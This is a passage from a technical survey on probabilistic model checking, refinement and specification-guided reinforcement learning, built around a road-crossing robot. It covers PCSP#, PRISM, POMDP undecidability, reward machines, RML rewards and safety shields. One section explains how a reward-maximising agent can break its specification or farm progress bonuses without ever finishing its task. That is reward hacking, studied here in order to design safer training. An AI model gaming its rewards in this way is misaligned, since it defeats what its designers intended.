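Hidden state can make bounds over all schedulers much too wide, although the bounds remain correct for the real robot. The process Trusting can use only the readings it has received, but the scheduler that resolves the open choices in Robot can use the full state, including whether Road has become Clear or Car. It can ignore the sensor and never crash by going only when the road is clear, a policy no real robot could follow. Narrower bounds require a partially observable model. A process with finitely many states can represent a policy for such a model only if the agent needs limited memory.

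With several agents, a single scheduler resolves all the open choices. It can therefore coordinate agents that cannot communicate, or make one agent sabotage another. An MDP cannot represent agents that each pursue their own reward, so modeling them requires a game model.

Sun and colleagues define PCSP# without rewards. *A Model Checker for Hierarchical Probabilistic Real-time Systems* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2012) describes the implementation in PAT of its successor, PRTS, which assigns a rational number to each visible event and computes the lowest and highest expected totals. The model checker PRISM can attach rewards to states or transitions, but *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker) defines these rewards as non-negative, so the modeller would have to count crashes separately. Its reward formulas also add up rewards without a discount factor, so the checker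 may compute a different quantity from the one the agent learned to maximise. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) instead generates rewards from a specification of event sequences.

### What fits badly

A robot's position and speed are continuous, but these models need finitely many states, so the modeller has to divide the ranges into cells. The number of combinations grows quickly. *Sports Analytics Using Probabilistic Model Checking and Deep Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a football match with 20 outfield players. If each can be in any of 12 cells, there are 12²⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10²¹.

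Learned perception is also difficult to describe. In the model, the crossing robot's sensor has one error rate, and its errors in different rounds are independent. A neural network that misreads a dark car in fog will probably misread it again a moment later, so a second look helps less than the model predicts. A model can include the weather in its state and use a different error rate for each kind of weather. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) similarly lets the designer make the probability of one percept depend on others. But someone still has to choose the conditions that matter and measure the error rate in each.

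The probabilities are often unknown. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn from samples without knowing the transition function, but a pcase requires every probability to be specified. In *Action Sequence Modeling for Tactical Training in Handball*, Wildman, Nemes and Hou model handball in PCSP# and calculate the success rates of passes from match statistics, but in their basic model they simply estimate how often the centre back passes to each teammate.

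Liu and colleagues build a tennis model entirely from counts. If N(s, a) is the number of times a player took action *a* in state *s*, they estimate

```
π(a | s)      = N(s, a) / N(s)
P(s′ | s, a)  = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)
```

Their PCSP# code multiplies the two estimates and puts the results into a single pcase. In their example, a serve to the T (the middle of the court) has weight 20 for landing in, 8 for winning the point outright and 13 for a fault. These add up to 41, because the player serves to the T 41% of the time. The model is therefore generative, in the sense of the previous section, and the policy is already fixed. For an agent that learns where to serve, the policy and the transition probabilities have to be separated again:

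```
Serve = (serveT    → pcase { 20 : in → …; 8 : winner → …; 13 : fault → … })
      □ (serveWide → pcase { 25 : in → …; 5 : winner → …; 19 : fault → … })
      □ (serveBody → pcase {  7 : in → …; 3 : fault → … })
```

A serve to the T now has a probability of 20/41, or about 0.49, of landing in without winning the point outright, no matter how often the agent chooses it.

Counts also hide any differences that the states leave out. Against Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal served to the T 84.9% of the time at 0–0 but 23.8% at 40–AD. Liu and colleagues left the score out of their model to keep it simple enough for players to understand, so it averages over such differences.

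### PRISM, Modest and JANI

Most probabilistic models of learning environments use languages that are further from CSP. PRISM's language comes from Reactive Modules, a formalism that describes systems by their variables. A model consists of modules, and each module has variables and a list of commands. A command has an optional action label, a condition for when it can happen, and a distribution over updates. The road looks like this:

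```
mdp
module Road
  phase : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 new round, 1 decide, 2 crossed, 3 crash
  car   : bool init false;
  seen  : bool init false; // the sensor's reading

  [look] phase=0 -> 0.76 : (car'=false) & (seen'=false) & (phase'=1)
                  + 0.04 : (car'=false) & (seen'=true)  & (phase'=1)
                  + 0.19 : (car'=true)  & (seen'=true)  & (phase'=1)
                  + 0.01 : (car'=true)  & (seen'=false) & (phase'=1);
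  [go]   phase=1 & !car -> (phase'=2);
  [go]   phase=1 & car  -> (phase'=3);
  [wait] phase=1        -> (phase'=0);
endmodule
```

The variable *phase* sets the order of steps, as "and then" does in CSP. To add the trusting policy, a modeller writes a second module whose *go* command requires *seen* to be false and whose *wait* command requires it to be true. According to the PRISM manual's page *Composition and synchronisation*, commands with the same label in different modules happen together, as in CSP. The probabilities of their updates multiply, so updates with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 occur together with probability 0.72. PCSP# instead resolves each pcase in its own step.

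PRISM modules can read one another's variables but can change only their own. A modeller could therefore give the robot perfect sight by mistakenly using *car* instead of *seen* in the robot's conditions. A CSP process cannot read another process's local state, but PCSP#'s global variables make the same kind of mistake possible.

PRISM has operators that its manual describes as CSP-based. An optional expression at the end of a model can use them to run modules in parallel, with or without synchronisation, and to hide or rename actions. But each module must appear exactly once in this expression, and is still written internally as a flat list of commands. So PRISM is a state-based language for MDPs and other probabilistic models, with some process algebra at the top level.

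Modest is closer to process algebra because it builds behaviour by nesting and combining terms, but it also has loops, exception handling and other constructs familiar to programmers. It can express nondeterminism, probabilistic branching, and both fixed and random delays.

JANI is a file format for exchanging models between tools. A JANI model is a network of automata with variables, based on the same kind of model that PRISM uses. It defines joint steps by listing the action each automaton contributes, an idea taken from CADP, a toolset with roots in process algebra. A JANI version of Racetrack, a game in which a vehicle must reach a goal on a grid without crashing, uses one automaton for the vehicle and another for collision checks. The vehicle has nine possible accelerations in each step, and its position and velocity are bounded integers. An array stores the track, so a new track requires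 changing only the array.

The Modest Toolset includes *moconv*, which converts models between Modest and JANI, as PV3's *Modest Toolset* page describes. A modeller can therefore write an environment in Modest, convert it, and use it with tools that read only JANI. One such tool, MoGym, turns JANI models into training environments for reinforcement learning.

### Direct uses with reinforcement learning

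Very little published work applies a process algebra directly to reinforcement learning. The sports models in PCSP# come closest. When a match has too many states for an exact calculation, Dong and colleagues estimate the probability of winning from each state with a linear function. They repeatedly update the estimates for a random sample of states, refit the function, and then improve the result by searching ahead through possible moves. Reinforcement learning uses similar methods, but here the transition probabilities are known, so no trial and error is needed. The model has only one agent, but Dong and colleagues planned to add a second and let the two learn by playing against each other.

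CSP is more established in ordinary robot software. RoboChart is a diagram language for robot controllers with a formal meaning in CSP. RoboStar's *Exploration* report uses a CSP process to express the requirement that an exploration robot stop after a command. The process allows any behaviour until a command arrives and then requires a call to the stop operation. The refinement checker FDR compares the model with this process. The developers revised the model several times until it met all the requirements.

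Ye (2021) describes an extension that adds probabilistic choice to RoboChart. FDR cannot check probabilistic extensions of CSP (*Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty*, 2023), so these models are checked with PRISM instead. *RoboCertProb* (2024) therefore defines their semantics directly as Markov chains and MDPs. None of this work involves a learning agent. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024) model neural-network controllers in the same framework, but in their slides they mention reinforcement learning only as a reason for using such networks.

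The situation is similar for mCRL2, a process algebra with data and its own toolset. *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026) lists an analysis of slot machines among its probabilistic applications, but none seem to involve reinforcement learning. This is less certain for CCS and PEPA. Izzo and colleagues translate robot plans into PRISM models without a process algebra or learning. The result is a Markov chain if every plan has its own trigger, but if two plans share a trigger, the choice between them stays open and the result is an MDP, so a learned policy could make that choice. Tools that combine learning with model checking, such as *COOL-MC* (2022), work with MDPs rather than CSP terms.

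Functional programming is another way to specify learning problems. In *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023) write both the environment and a family of learning algorithms as mathematical functions. They generate tests that compare an implementation with this specification. To evaluate the tests, they introduced small faults into the programs. The tests caught 90% of the faults for three quarters of the agents, and general tests that need no adaptation to the problem caught almost half of all the faults. The tests check for programming errors in the environment and the learning algorithm, so a program that passes them can still learn a policy that crashes the robot.

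## How is desired behaviour specified and conformance calculated?

A model of the environment describes what can happen to an agent. To check the agent, its designer also has to describe acceptable behaviour. This description can be a specification process, a temporal-logic formula or a reward function, and each suits different requirements.

### Three ways to state a requirement

A specification process defines the set of permitted traces. Suppose that the robot from the road-crossing example should be careful after traffic: once its sensor has read "car", it may go only after two clear readings in a row. The rule takes a few lines:

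```
Rule = (seeClear → ((go → Done) □ (wait → Rule)))
     □ (seeCar → wait → Hold)
Hold = (seeClear → wait → Rule) □ (seeCar → wait → Hold)
Done = (crossed → Stop) □ (crash → Stop)
```

The process is in state Hold after a car reading, and the next clear reading takes it back to Rule. Because the states act as memory, this notation is good for rules about order, counting and protocols. But it can only refer to events, so it cannot directly express the requirement "never go while a car is present", because the presence of a car is not an event in the model. The designer would have to add an event for it or forbid *crash* instead.

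In linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe single runs, the same rule is

```
G (seeCar ⇒ (¬go W (seeClear ∧ X X seeClear)))
```

Here X means "at the next step", and *a* W *b* means that *a* holds until *b* does, or forever. The formula is shorter but more fragile, because it relies on exactly one event occurring between two readings. Formulas are better than specification processes for expressing requirements such as "the robot eventually crosses", and they can refer to variables. For example, Sun and colleagues require that the count of missed heartbeats in their pacemaker model never exceed 10.

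Formulas work poorly for long protocols. Sun and colleagues point out that a formula could in theory replace a specification process, but would often be too large to check. According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, the worst-case time for checking a formula on an MDP grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length for LTL, but only linearly for PCTL, which restricts how temporal operators can be combined.

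A reward function is good at expressing preferences between acceptable results, such as crossing sooner rather than later, but worse at expressing limits. Suppose that crossing has a reward of 1, a crash has a penalty of c, and there is no discounting. Going on a clear reading then earns (76 − c)/77 on average, because 76 of every 77 clear readings are correct. The best policy is therefore to go on a clear reading if c is 75, but never to go if c is 77. A designer who wants a crash probability of at most 2% has to work out which penalties lead to it, whereas in PCTL they can write the limit directly as P≤0.02 [ F crash ]. Discounting adds another problem because it reduces the penalty for late crashes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash after 500 steps counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

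### Requiring progress

The following robot never crosses the road:

```
Waiting = (seeClear → wait → Waiting) □ (seeCar → wait → Waiting)
```

It satisfies Rule, because trace refinement cannot demand progress.

Failures refinement can rule this robot out. A *failure* is a trace together with a set of events that the process may refuse after it. In the standard definition, which Morgan and colleagues use, a system refines a specification if every failure and every divergence of the system is also one of the specification. The designer can therefore require the robot to be willing to go after a clear reading:

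```
Keen = (seeClear → ((go → Stop) □ ((wait → Keen) ⊓ Stop)))
     □ (seeCar → wait → Keen)
```

The internal choice makes waiting optional after a clear reading, but *go* is available whichever option is chosen. Waiting fails the check because it refuses *go* after ⟨seeClear⟩, which Keen never does, even though all of Waiting's traces are also traces of Keen. The policy Trusting, which performs *go* after a clear reading and waits otherwise, passes. An agent that refuses the reading *seeCar* also fails.

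Keen requires the robot to go at the first clear reading. A designer who only wants the robot to get across eventually can hide every event except *crossed* and *crash* and use the specification *crossed* → STOP. Waiting then fails because it diverges, meaning that it runs forever without a visible event. Trusting also fails in plain CSP, because its sensor might read "car" forever and because it might crash. PCSP, the version of CSP with probabilistic choice, is more useful here because it gives the probability of meeting the specification. In each round, Trusting crosses with probability 0.76, crashes with probability 0.01 and otherwise starts again. If x is its probability of meeting the specification, then x = 0.76 + 0.23x, so x is about 0.987. For Waiting, the probability is 0.

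### The refinement check step by step

PCSP# is a CSP-based language whose models are MDPs. Sun and colleagues use a four-step algorithm to calculate the probability that a PCSP# system M trace-refines a specification L.

1. **Normalise the specification.** The checker groups all the states of L that the same trace can reach, so that each trace leads to exactly one group. If L does not permit a trace, the trace leads to the empty group.
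2. **Form the product MDP.** Each state of the product pairs a state of M with a group. An invisible step of M changes only the first part of the pair, and its probabilities stay the same. A visible event changes both parts.
3. **Mark the violations.** The marked set G contains every pair whose group is empty, which means that M has just done something L does not permit.
4. **Compute reachability.** The checker calculates the lowest and highest probabilities, over all schedulers, of reaching G.

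The pacemaker shows what normalisation does. Sun and colleagues specify a healthy heart as follows, where *paceA* and *paceV* are pulses that the pacemaker supplies:

```
OKHrt = (pulseA → pulseV → OKHrt) □ (pulseA → paceV → OKHrt)
      □ (paceA  → pulseV → OKHrt) □ (paceA  → paceV → OKHrt)
```

After *pulseA*, the specification could be in either of the first two branches. Normalisation puts these two states into one group, from which both *pulseV* and *paceV* are possible. The specification shrinks to two groups, one for the start of a beat and one for the middle, plus the empty group. In the worst case, though, the number of groups is exponential in the number of states of L.

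The main theorem connects the reachability results to refinement:

```
Pmin(M refines L) = 1 − Pmax(reach G)
Pmax(M refines L) = 1 − Pmin(reach G)
```

The specification contains no probabilities, so under any given scheduler, every path of M corresponds to a path of the product with the same probability and trace. The product path reaches G exactly when L does not permit that trace. The probabilities of conforming and of reaching G therefore add up to 1, so a scheduler that minimises one maximises the other.

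Suppose we check Trusting against Rule. With probability 0.77 the first reading is clear and the robot goes, as Rule permits. With probability 0.23 the first reading is "car", so the robot waits and the specification moves to Hold. Hold requires the robot to wait again at the next clear reading, but the robot goes and the product enters G. A clear reading eventually comes with probability 1, so Trusting conforms to Rule with probability 1 − 0.23 = 0.77.

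If the robot's decisions are not yet fixed, the two bounds are much further apart. One scheduler waits for the first car reading, then goes, and reaches G with probability 1, so Pmin(M refines L) is 0. Another always waits and never reaches G, so Pmax(M refines L) is 1.

Checkers usually compute reachability probabilities by value iteration, which starts from zero and repeatedly updates each state's probability from those of its successors. For the probability that Trusting crashes before it crosses, the update is x ← 0.01 + 0.23x, which gives 0.01, 0.0123, 0.01283 and so on, approaching 0.01299. The checker stops when the values hardly change, so the result is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the stopping rule. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a children's board game in which the highest probability of winning is 0.631. The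 checker Storm returned 0.582 when they loosened its precision setting from 0.000001 to 0.1.

### How fast is it?

Sun and colleagues compared refinement checking in PAT, their model checker, with temporal-logic checking in PRISM on standard models of distributed algorithms. N is the size of the model, for example the number of philosophers.

| Model | N | PAT (seconds) | PRISM (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
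| Mutual exclusion | 5 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mutual exclusion | 10 | 81.2 | 3.1 |
| Randomised consensus | 4 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Randomised consensus | 8 | 19.6 | 14.6 |
| Dining philosophers | 5 | 3.3 | 37.8 |
| Dining philosophers | 6 | 53.1 | 389.3 |

PAT was far slower than PRISM on mutual exclusion, similar on consensus, and seven to eleven times faster on the dining philosophers, partly because its model of that problem had fewer states. PRISM processed more states per second. The comparison dates from 2010, and both tools have changed since. All the models satisfied their properties with probability 1, so these times are also weak evidence of how fast either tool would check systems that sometimes fail.

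The same algorithm can speed up the checking of an LTL formula, but only if the formula or its negation is a safety property. For example, the negation of "the robot eventually crosses" is a safety property. The usual method translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, which can be very large, and then searches the product for sets of states in which a run can stay forever. PAT skips both steps for these formulas and treats them as specification processes. For one such property of the mutual exclusion model with eight processes, this cut PAT's time from 8,901 seconds to 94. For a network protocol with three stations, PAT still took 6.1 seconds with the shortcut, while PRISM took 1.7.

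### Why the specification contains no probabilities

Sun and colleagues allow probabilities in the system but not in the specification. They argue that components are unreliable, but that correct behaviour usually does not depend on how often they fail. A designer can therefore ask how likely the robot is to follow Rule, but cannot write a rule that itself contains a probabilistic choice.

There is also a computational reason. A system MDP refines a specification MDP if, for every scheduler of the system, the specification has a scheduler that gives every trace the same probability. In *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes*, Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi (2015) prove that checking this is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This holds even if the system is a Markov chain, which has no open choices.

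If the specification is a Markov chain, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the probabilities must still match exactly. A robot that crashes less often than specified would fail the check. Exact matching is more useful for anonymity, where an observer should be unable to tell two systems apart.

### Conforming forever

Morgan and colleagues use a small PCSP example to show that "does the system meet the specification?" can be the wrong question. The event *s* is a success and *f* is a failure. The specification Spec_k forbids more than k failures in a row, while the process Imp_p succeeds with probability p each time:

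```
Spec_k = S(0)
S(n)   = (s → S(0)) ⊓ (f → S(n+1))     for n < k
S(k)   = s → S(0)

Imp_p  = (s → Imp_p) p⊕ (f → Imp_p)
```

For any p below 1 and any finite k, the probability that Imp_p conforms forever is 0. A run of k + 1 failures may be very unlikely at any given moment, but it has infinitely many chances to occur. Since this probability is 0 for both excellent and terrible systems, it can't be used to choose between them.

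Morgan and colleagues therefore replace Spec_k with a finite specification that applies to the first n events and permits anything afterwards. The probability of meeting it is easy to calculate. Take p = 0.9 and k = 1, so that two failures in a row are forbidden, and let aₙ be the probability of conforming for n events. A conforming run starts either with a success or with a failure followed by a success, which gives

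```
aₙ = 0.9 · aₙ₋₁ + 0.1 · 0.9 · aₙ₋₂,     a₀ = a₁ = 1
```

The next values are 0.99, 0.981 and 0.972. Over longer periods the probability falls towards 0, and a more tolerant specification only delays this:

| Number of events | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.0001 |

A safety claim about a system that runs indefinitely with a constant risk of failure therefore needs a horizon or a rate. For example, "conforms for 100 events with probability 0.40" gives a horizon, and "the first violation comes after 110 events on average" gives a rate for the same system.

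The pacemaker has this problem too. In the earlier example, it leaves 0.046% of beats uncorrected, so at 70 beats a minute the first uncorrected beat comes after about half an hour on average. The model therefore conforms to OKHrt forever with probability 0, even if one hides the bookkeeping event *add*, which OKHrt does not mention.

### Horizons for the crossing robot

Under the policy Trusting, the robot crashes with probability 0.01 in each round. If the task ends at the first crossing, no separate horizon is needed. The robot crashes before it gets across with probability 0.01/0.77, or about 1.3%.

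If the robot instead starts a new round after every crossing, the probability of a crash within n rounds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for 10 rounds and 63% for 100. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 rounds, the designer would have to reduce the risk per round from 0.01 to about 0.00001.

A horizon can also change which policy is best. Suppose the robot should maximise its probability of crossing within ten rounds. In the tenth round it should go even if it reads "car", because the reading is wrong 17% of the time and waiting guarantees failure. The best policy therefore depends on the round, and the checker has to add a round counter to the model, which multiplies the number of states.

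### What the scheduler can see

These figures are for one fixed policy. If the robot's choices are left open, a scheduler with access to the road's true state can make the probability of crashing before the first crossing 0, by going only when the road is clear, or 1, by going only when a car is coming. A real robot has only its readings, so its safest policy is to go only on a clear reading and its most dangerous is to go only on a car reading. A car reading is correct with probability 0.19/0.23.

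| What the scheduler sees | Highest probability of crossing | Highest probability of crashing |
|---|---|---|
| The road | 1 | 1 |
| Only the sensor readings | 0.987 | 0.826 |

A designer who relied on the full-information bounds might wrongly think this sensor allowed perfect safety, or might reject a robot over a crash probability higher than any policy using its sensor could produce.

The gap can be smaller. In the board game that Volk and colleagues model, players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives, and they can sometimes choose which fruit to pick. Hiding the number of fruit on each tree makes no difference, because players can count what they have picked. If someone secretly steals fruit before the game starts, counting is no longer enough, and the best probability of winning is 0.6657 for a player who sees the trees and 0.6599 for one who does not.

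Systems with several components have the same difficulty. Giro and D'Argenio argue in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* that the usual maximum and minimum probabilities are too extreme when components share little information. They restrict the check to distributed schedulers, which preserve the separation between components. The resulting probabilities are "neither decidable nor approximable", as the paper's subtitle states.

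### Why partial information makes the problem undecidable

A policy for a partially observable MDP (POMDP) can use the whole history of observations and actions, so there are infinitely many policies to consider. No finite amount of memory is enough for every problem.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches a target with a probability above a certain threshold. The proof starts from a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can run any program. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine will halt. The proof turns the machine into a POMDP in which the agent gets the same observation at every step, so a policy without randomness is just a fixed sequence of actions. If the machine halts, the agent can get above the threshold by repeating a particular sequence often enough.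 If the machine never halts, no policy gets above the threshold. An algorithm that could decide whether a good enough policy exists would therefore also solve the halting problem.

In general, no algorithm can even approximate the best probability of reaching a target in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that no algorithm can always tell whether this probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when it is certain to be one or the other. If the agent can observe the full state, the probability can be computed in polynomial time.

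According to Fijalkow and colleagues, the highest probability of staying safe forever can be approximated in every POMDP. By the refinement theorem, so can Pmax(M refines L), the conformance of the best possible policy. But Pmin(M refines L) depends on the highest probability of reaching a marked state, which cannot be approximated in general. So for an agent with limited information, it is generally harder to guarantee that every policy is safe than to estimate how safe the best one could be.

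Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that stays safe with a probability above a given threshold. An approximation can fail to settle this if the best policy's true probability of staying safe is extremely close to the threshold.

Some cases are still manageable. The crossing robot is easy because the model draws the traffic afresh each round, so old readings contain no information about the current traffic. With a finite horizon, the problem is decidable, but solving it can take a very long time. For other POMDPs, PRISM and Storm compute a lower and an upper bound, but the two may never converge.

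Checking a given finite-memory policy is much easier, because combining it with the POMDP gives a finite Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse in polynomial time. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a robot on a small grid that sees only the colour of its cell, and each of its moves succeeds with probability 0.9. Their policy has four memory states. It moves the robot right three times and then back and forth between two safe cells, so the robot avoids the bad cells forever with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

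Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any policy stays safe with a probability above the threshold, some finite-memory policy does too. A program that tries larger and larger finite-memory policies will therefore eventually find such a policy if one exists, but otherwise may never stop searching.

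## How can a specification guide learning?

A specification can help train an agent as well as test it. It can supply the rewards or determine which actions the agent may take. A model checker can also use it to find an agent's mistakes, so that the agent can practise on them. The published methods work with MDPs and automata rather than CSP or CCS terms, although one of the specification languages, RML, is close to a process algebra.

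### Reward machines

In the road-crossing example, Rule allows the robot to go after a clear reading unless the reading before that was "car". An ordinary reward function cannot express this because it depends only on the current state and action, so it assigns the same reward to going on a clear reading whatever the earlier reading was.

A reward machine adds the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine that changes state in response to events, and each of its states has its own reward function. For Rule it could look like this:

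| Machine state | Reading and action | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | clear, *go* | +1 | finished |
| Ready | clear, *wait* | 0 | Ready |
| Ready | car, *wait* | 0 | Hold |
| Hold | clear, *wait* | 0 | Ready |
| Hold | car, *wait* | 0 | Hold |
| Hold | clear, *go* | −1 | finished |
| Ready or Hold | car, *go* | −1 | finished |

The agent observes the machine's state together with its own reading. The reward now depends only on this combined state and the action, so it is Markovian and standard learning algorithms can handle it.

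The combined states form the same kind of product that a refinement checker builds from a system and its specification. In their tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli point out that some policy that depends only on the current product state has the highest possible probability of satisfying a safety formula. An agent that observes the full product state therefore needs no other memory.

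### Rewards from the Runtime Monitoring Language

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot express a rule such as "visit A any number of times, then visit B the same number of times". In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli replace the machine with a term of the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which was designed for checking a system's events while the system runs.

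An RML term describes a set of event sequences. Terms can follow one another (sequence), interleave (shuffle), both hold for the same events (intersection) or be alternatives (union). They can also repeat, store values from events in variables, and branch on those values. For example, the term

```
a {let n; b(n) if (n > 2) c else d}
```

requires an event *a*, then an event *b* that carries a number n, and then *c* if n is greater than 2 or *d* otherwise. Each event rewrites the term into what remains to be done:

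| Event | Remaining term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | {let n; b(n) if (n > 2) c else d} | currently false |
| *b* with n = 3 | c | currently false |
| *c* | nothing | currently true |

"Currently false" means that the events so far do not satisfy the specification, but later events still could. The last verdict is "currently true", not final, because any further event would break the specification. If *b* had carried the number 2, the remaining term would have been *d*, and the event *c* would have produced the final verdict "false".

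The remaining term joins the agent's state, just as the state of a reward machine does. The reward can depend on the verdict and on whether the term has changed. Since terms can contain counters, the rule about A and B takes only three lines:

```
Main = A<1>
A<n> = a (A<n+1> ∨ B<n−1>)
B<n> = if (n > 0) b B<n−1> else b
```

These lines resemble a recursive CSP process with a parameter. RML's sequence corresponds to P ; Q in PCSP#, shuffle to P ||| Q, union to choice, and intersection to a parallel composition in which the two processes share every event. Like RML, a process algebra defines the steps of a process by rewriting a term after each event.

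But RML has no probabilities, hiding or internal choice, and an RML monitor cannot block an event as a parallel process can. RML also distinguishes finished sequences from unfinished ones, which trace refinement does not. Donnelly and colleagues leave open exactly which behaviours RML can express and which questions about its terms are decidable. RML is therefore close to the trace part of CSP with data added, but it lacks CSP's refinement checking.

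### What the RML experiments found

Donnelly and colleagues tested their method on a small grid with letters on some squares. When the agent reached A, it observed a number N between 1 and 10. It then had to visit B, then C, and then visit D N times. Visiting a letter out of order ended the task in failure. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each state and updates it after every step.

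The RML agent was compared with agents using counting reward automata, which are reward machines with counters. For N up to 3, it learned faster than the agent using ordinary Q-learning, but slower than the one using counterfactual Q-learning, which also uses each step to update the estimates for other machine states. Above 3, only the RML agent succeeded, but the designers of the automata had defined observations only up to 3, a limit they chose arbitrarily. The result above 3 therefore reflects the effort of writing specifications more than differences in learning.

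A second experiment compared the method with RMLGym, an earlier method that does not show the remaining term to the agent. N was fixed at 1, and training lasted 1,000 episodes. The RMLGym agent did not learn the task reliably. Agents that could see the term learned to succeed every time, whether or not they received extra rewards for progress.

In a third comparison, the task continues differently depending on whether N is below some number M. A designer has to write M branches for the other two kinds of reward machine, while the RML specification stays the same size as M grows.

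All the tasks were small enough for a table of values. In general, there can be infinitely many possible remaining terms, and Q-learning with a table may then never converge.

### Why rewards do not guarantee compliance

An agent that receives rewards for compliance still maximises the expected total reward, which is not the same as the probability of complying. The values from the RML experiments illustrate this. Completing the task earned 100, breaking the specification cost 40, and the discount factor was 0.9. (There were also small bonuses, which the following calculation ignores.)

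Suppose a careful route always completes the task but takes ten steps longer than a shortcut, which completes the task with probability p and otherwise breaks the specification. Discounted to the time when the shortcut would end, the careful route is worth 100 · 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, and the shortcut is worth 100p − 40(1 − p). The shortcut is therefore worth more whenever p is above 0.535, so an agent that has learned perfectly could break the specification in 46% of its runs.

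Bonuses for progress can also reward an agent that never finishes its task. Donnelly and colleagues gave 10 points each time the remaining term changed. That was harmless in their task, where the term only moves forward. But the machine for Rule can switch between Ready and Hold forever, so the same bonus would let the crossing robot keep collecting points without ever crossing.

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (*RLAF*, 2025) argue that numerical rewards often need calibration to prevent unintended behaviour, even when they come from a formal specification. Their method uses an automaton only to rank pairs of runs, for example by how many subgoals each run completed in the right order, and then learns a reward function from these rankings. They prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal if the rankings are consistent, the reward model is expressive enough and the agent explores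 sufficiently. This guarantee still applies only to the objective as a whole and does not limit how often the agent breaks a rule.

Neither reward machines nor RML rewards guarantee compliance during training, because the agent learns about penalties by incurring them. At best, training produces a policy with the highest expected reward, and someone still has to calculate how often that policy complies. These methods don't need a model of the environment's probabilities, but they need events to be detected correctly. If the robot's software fails to register a car reading, the machine stays in Ready and rewards the robot for breaking Rule.

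### Shields

A shield is a filter between the agent and its environment that blocks unsafe actions. The agent learns from the actions that remain.

The simplest shields prevent all violations. They use what Goodall and colleagues call the almost sure safe set, the set of all product states from which some policy can avoid a violation with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in this set. For Rule, the shield blocks *go* after a car reading and in the state Hold. The robot can always wait, so it always has a permitted action.

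In a process algebra, running the specification process in parallel with the agent has a similar effect to using a shield. But parallel composition blocks only the action that would break the rule, whereas a shield looks ahead and also blocks actions that could lead to a state where a violation may be unavoidable. Without this lookahead, the agent might reach a state in which the specification blocks every available action.

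Ruling out all risk is often too strict. Even after a clear reading, *go* leads to a crash with probability 1/77, or 1.3%, so a shield that blocks every action that could cause a crash would never let the robot cross.

Probabilistic shields can therefore work with a risk budget. Suppose that the robot has just taken a reading and may still crash with probability at most 2%. After a clear reading it may go, since 1.3% is within the budget. After a car reading, going has a crash probability of 83%. If the robot waits instead, it needs 1.3% of risk for a later crossing. The shield can therefore let it go with probability q only if

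```
q · 0.826 + (1 − q) · 0.013 ≤ 0.02
```

so q can be at most 0.9%.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a shield for finite MDPs in which the probabilities relevant to safety are known. The method uses value iteration to calculate the risks and adds safety information to each state. The agent stays within the safety bound throughout training, and the best policy the shield allows is also the best of all safe policies. Earlier methods with equally strict guarantees relied on linear programming, which becomes too slow for large models.

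The bound applies to each run, not to training as a whole. If each of 100 training runs has a 2% risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is 87%. After training, the guarantee holds only while the shield stays in place, because the agent may never have learned to avoid actions that the shield always blocked.

### Shields without an exact model

According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers seldom know the relevant probabilities. The paper's shields use sets of possible probabilities and keep the agent safe even in the worst case within those sets.

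Suppose the robot's designer knows only that the sensor's error rate is between 2% and 8%. At 8%, going when the reading is clear causes a crash with probability 0.016/0.752, or 2.1%, so the robot is not allowed to go every time the reading is clear. If more data narrows the range to between 4% and 6%, the worst-case crash probability falls to 1.6% and the restriction no longer applies.

The method learns these sets from samples and guarantees safety with high confidence. In the experiments in *Robust Shielding*, as in this example, agents earn more reward as the number of samples grows. The first samples must come from another source, such as a simulator or a cautious controller, because the shield cannot protect the agent until there is enough data to build it.

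*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model of the environment. Its shield also has a risk budget, but estimates the risk of each action with a learned function called a critic. The paper proves an upper bound on the expected cost of unsafe behaviour during training, and this bound depends only on the accuracy of a backup critic. In deterministic environments, the shield does not exclude the best safe policy. However, a critic that underestimates a danger can still let the agent take too much risk.

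### Limits on risky situations

A single limit on the probability of an accident allows an agent to enter very dangerous situations if it does so rarely. PCTL can exclude this by nesting one probability bound inside another. For example, a formula can require that, with high probability, the agent never enters a state from which an accident is likely.

Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, show that the two requirements can conflict. In their example, an agent chooses between two options:

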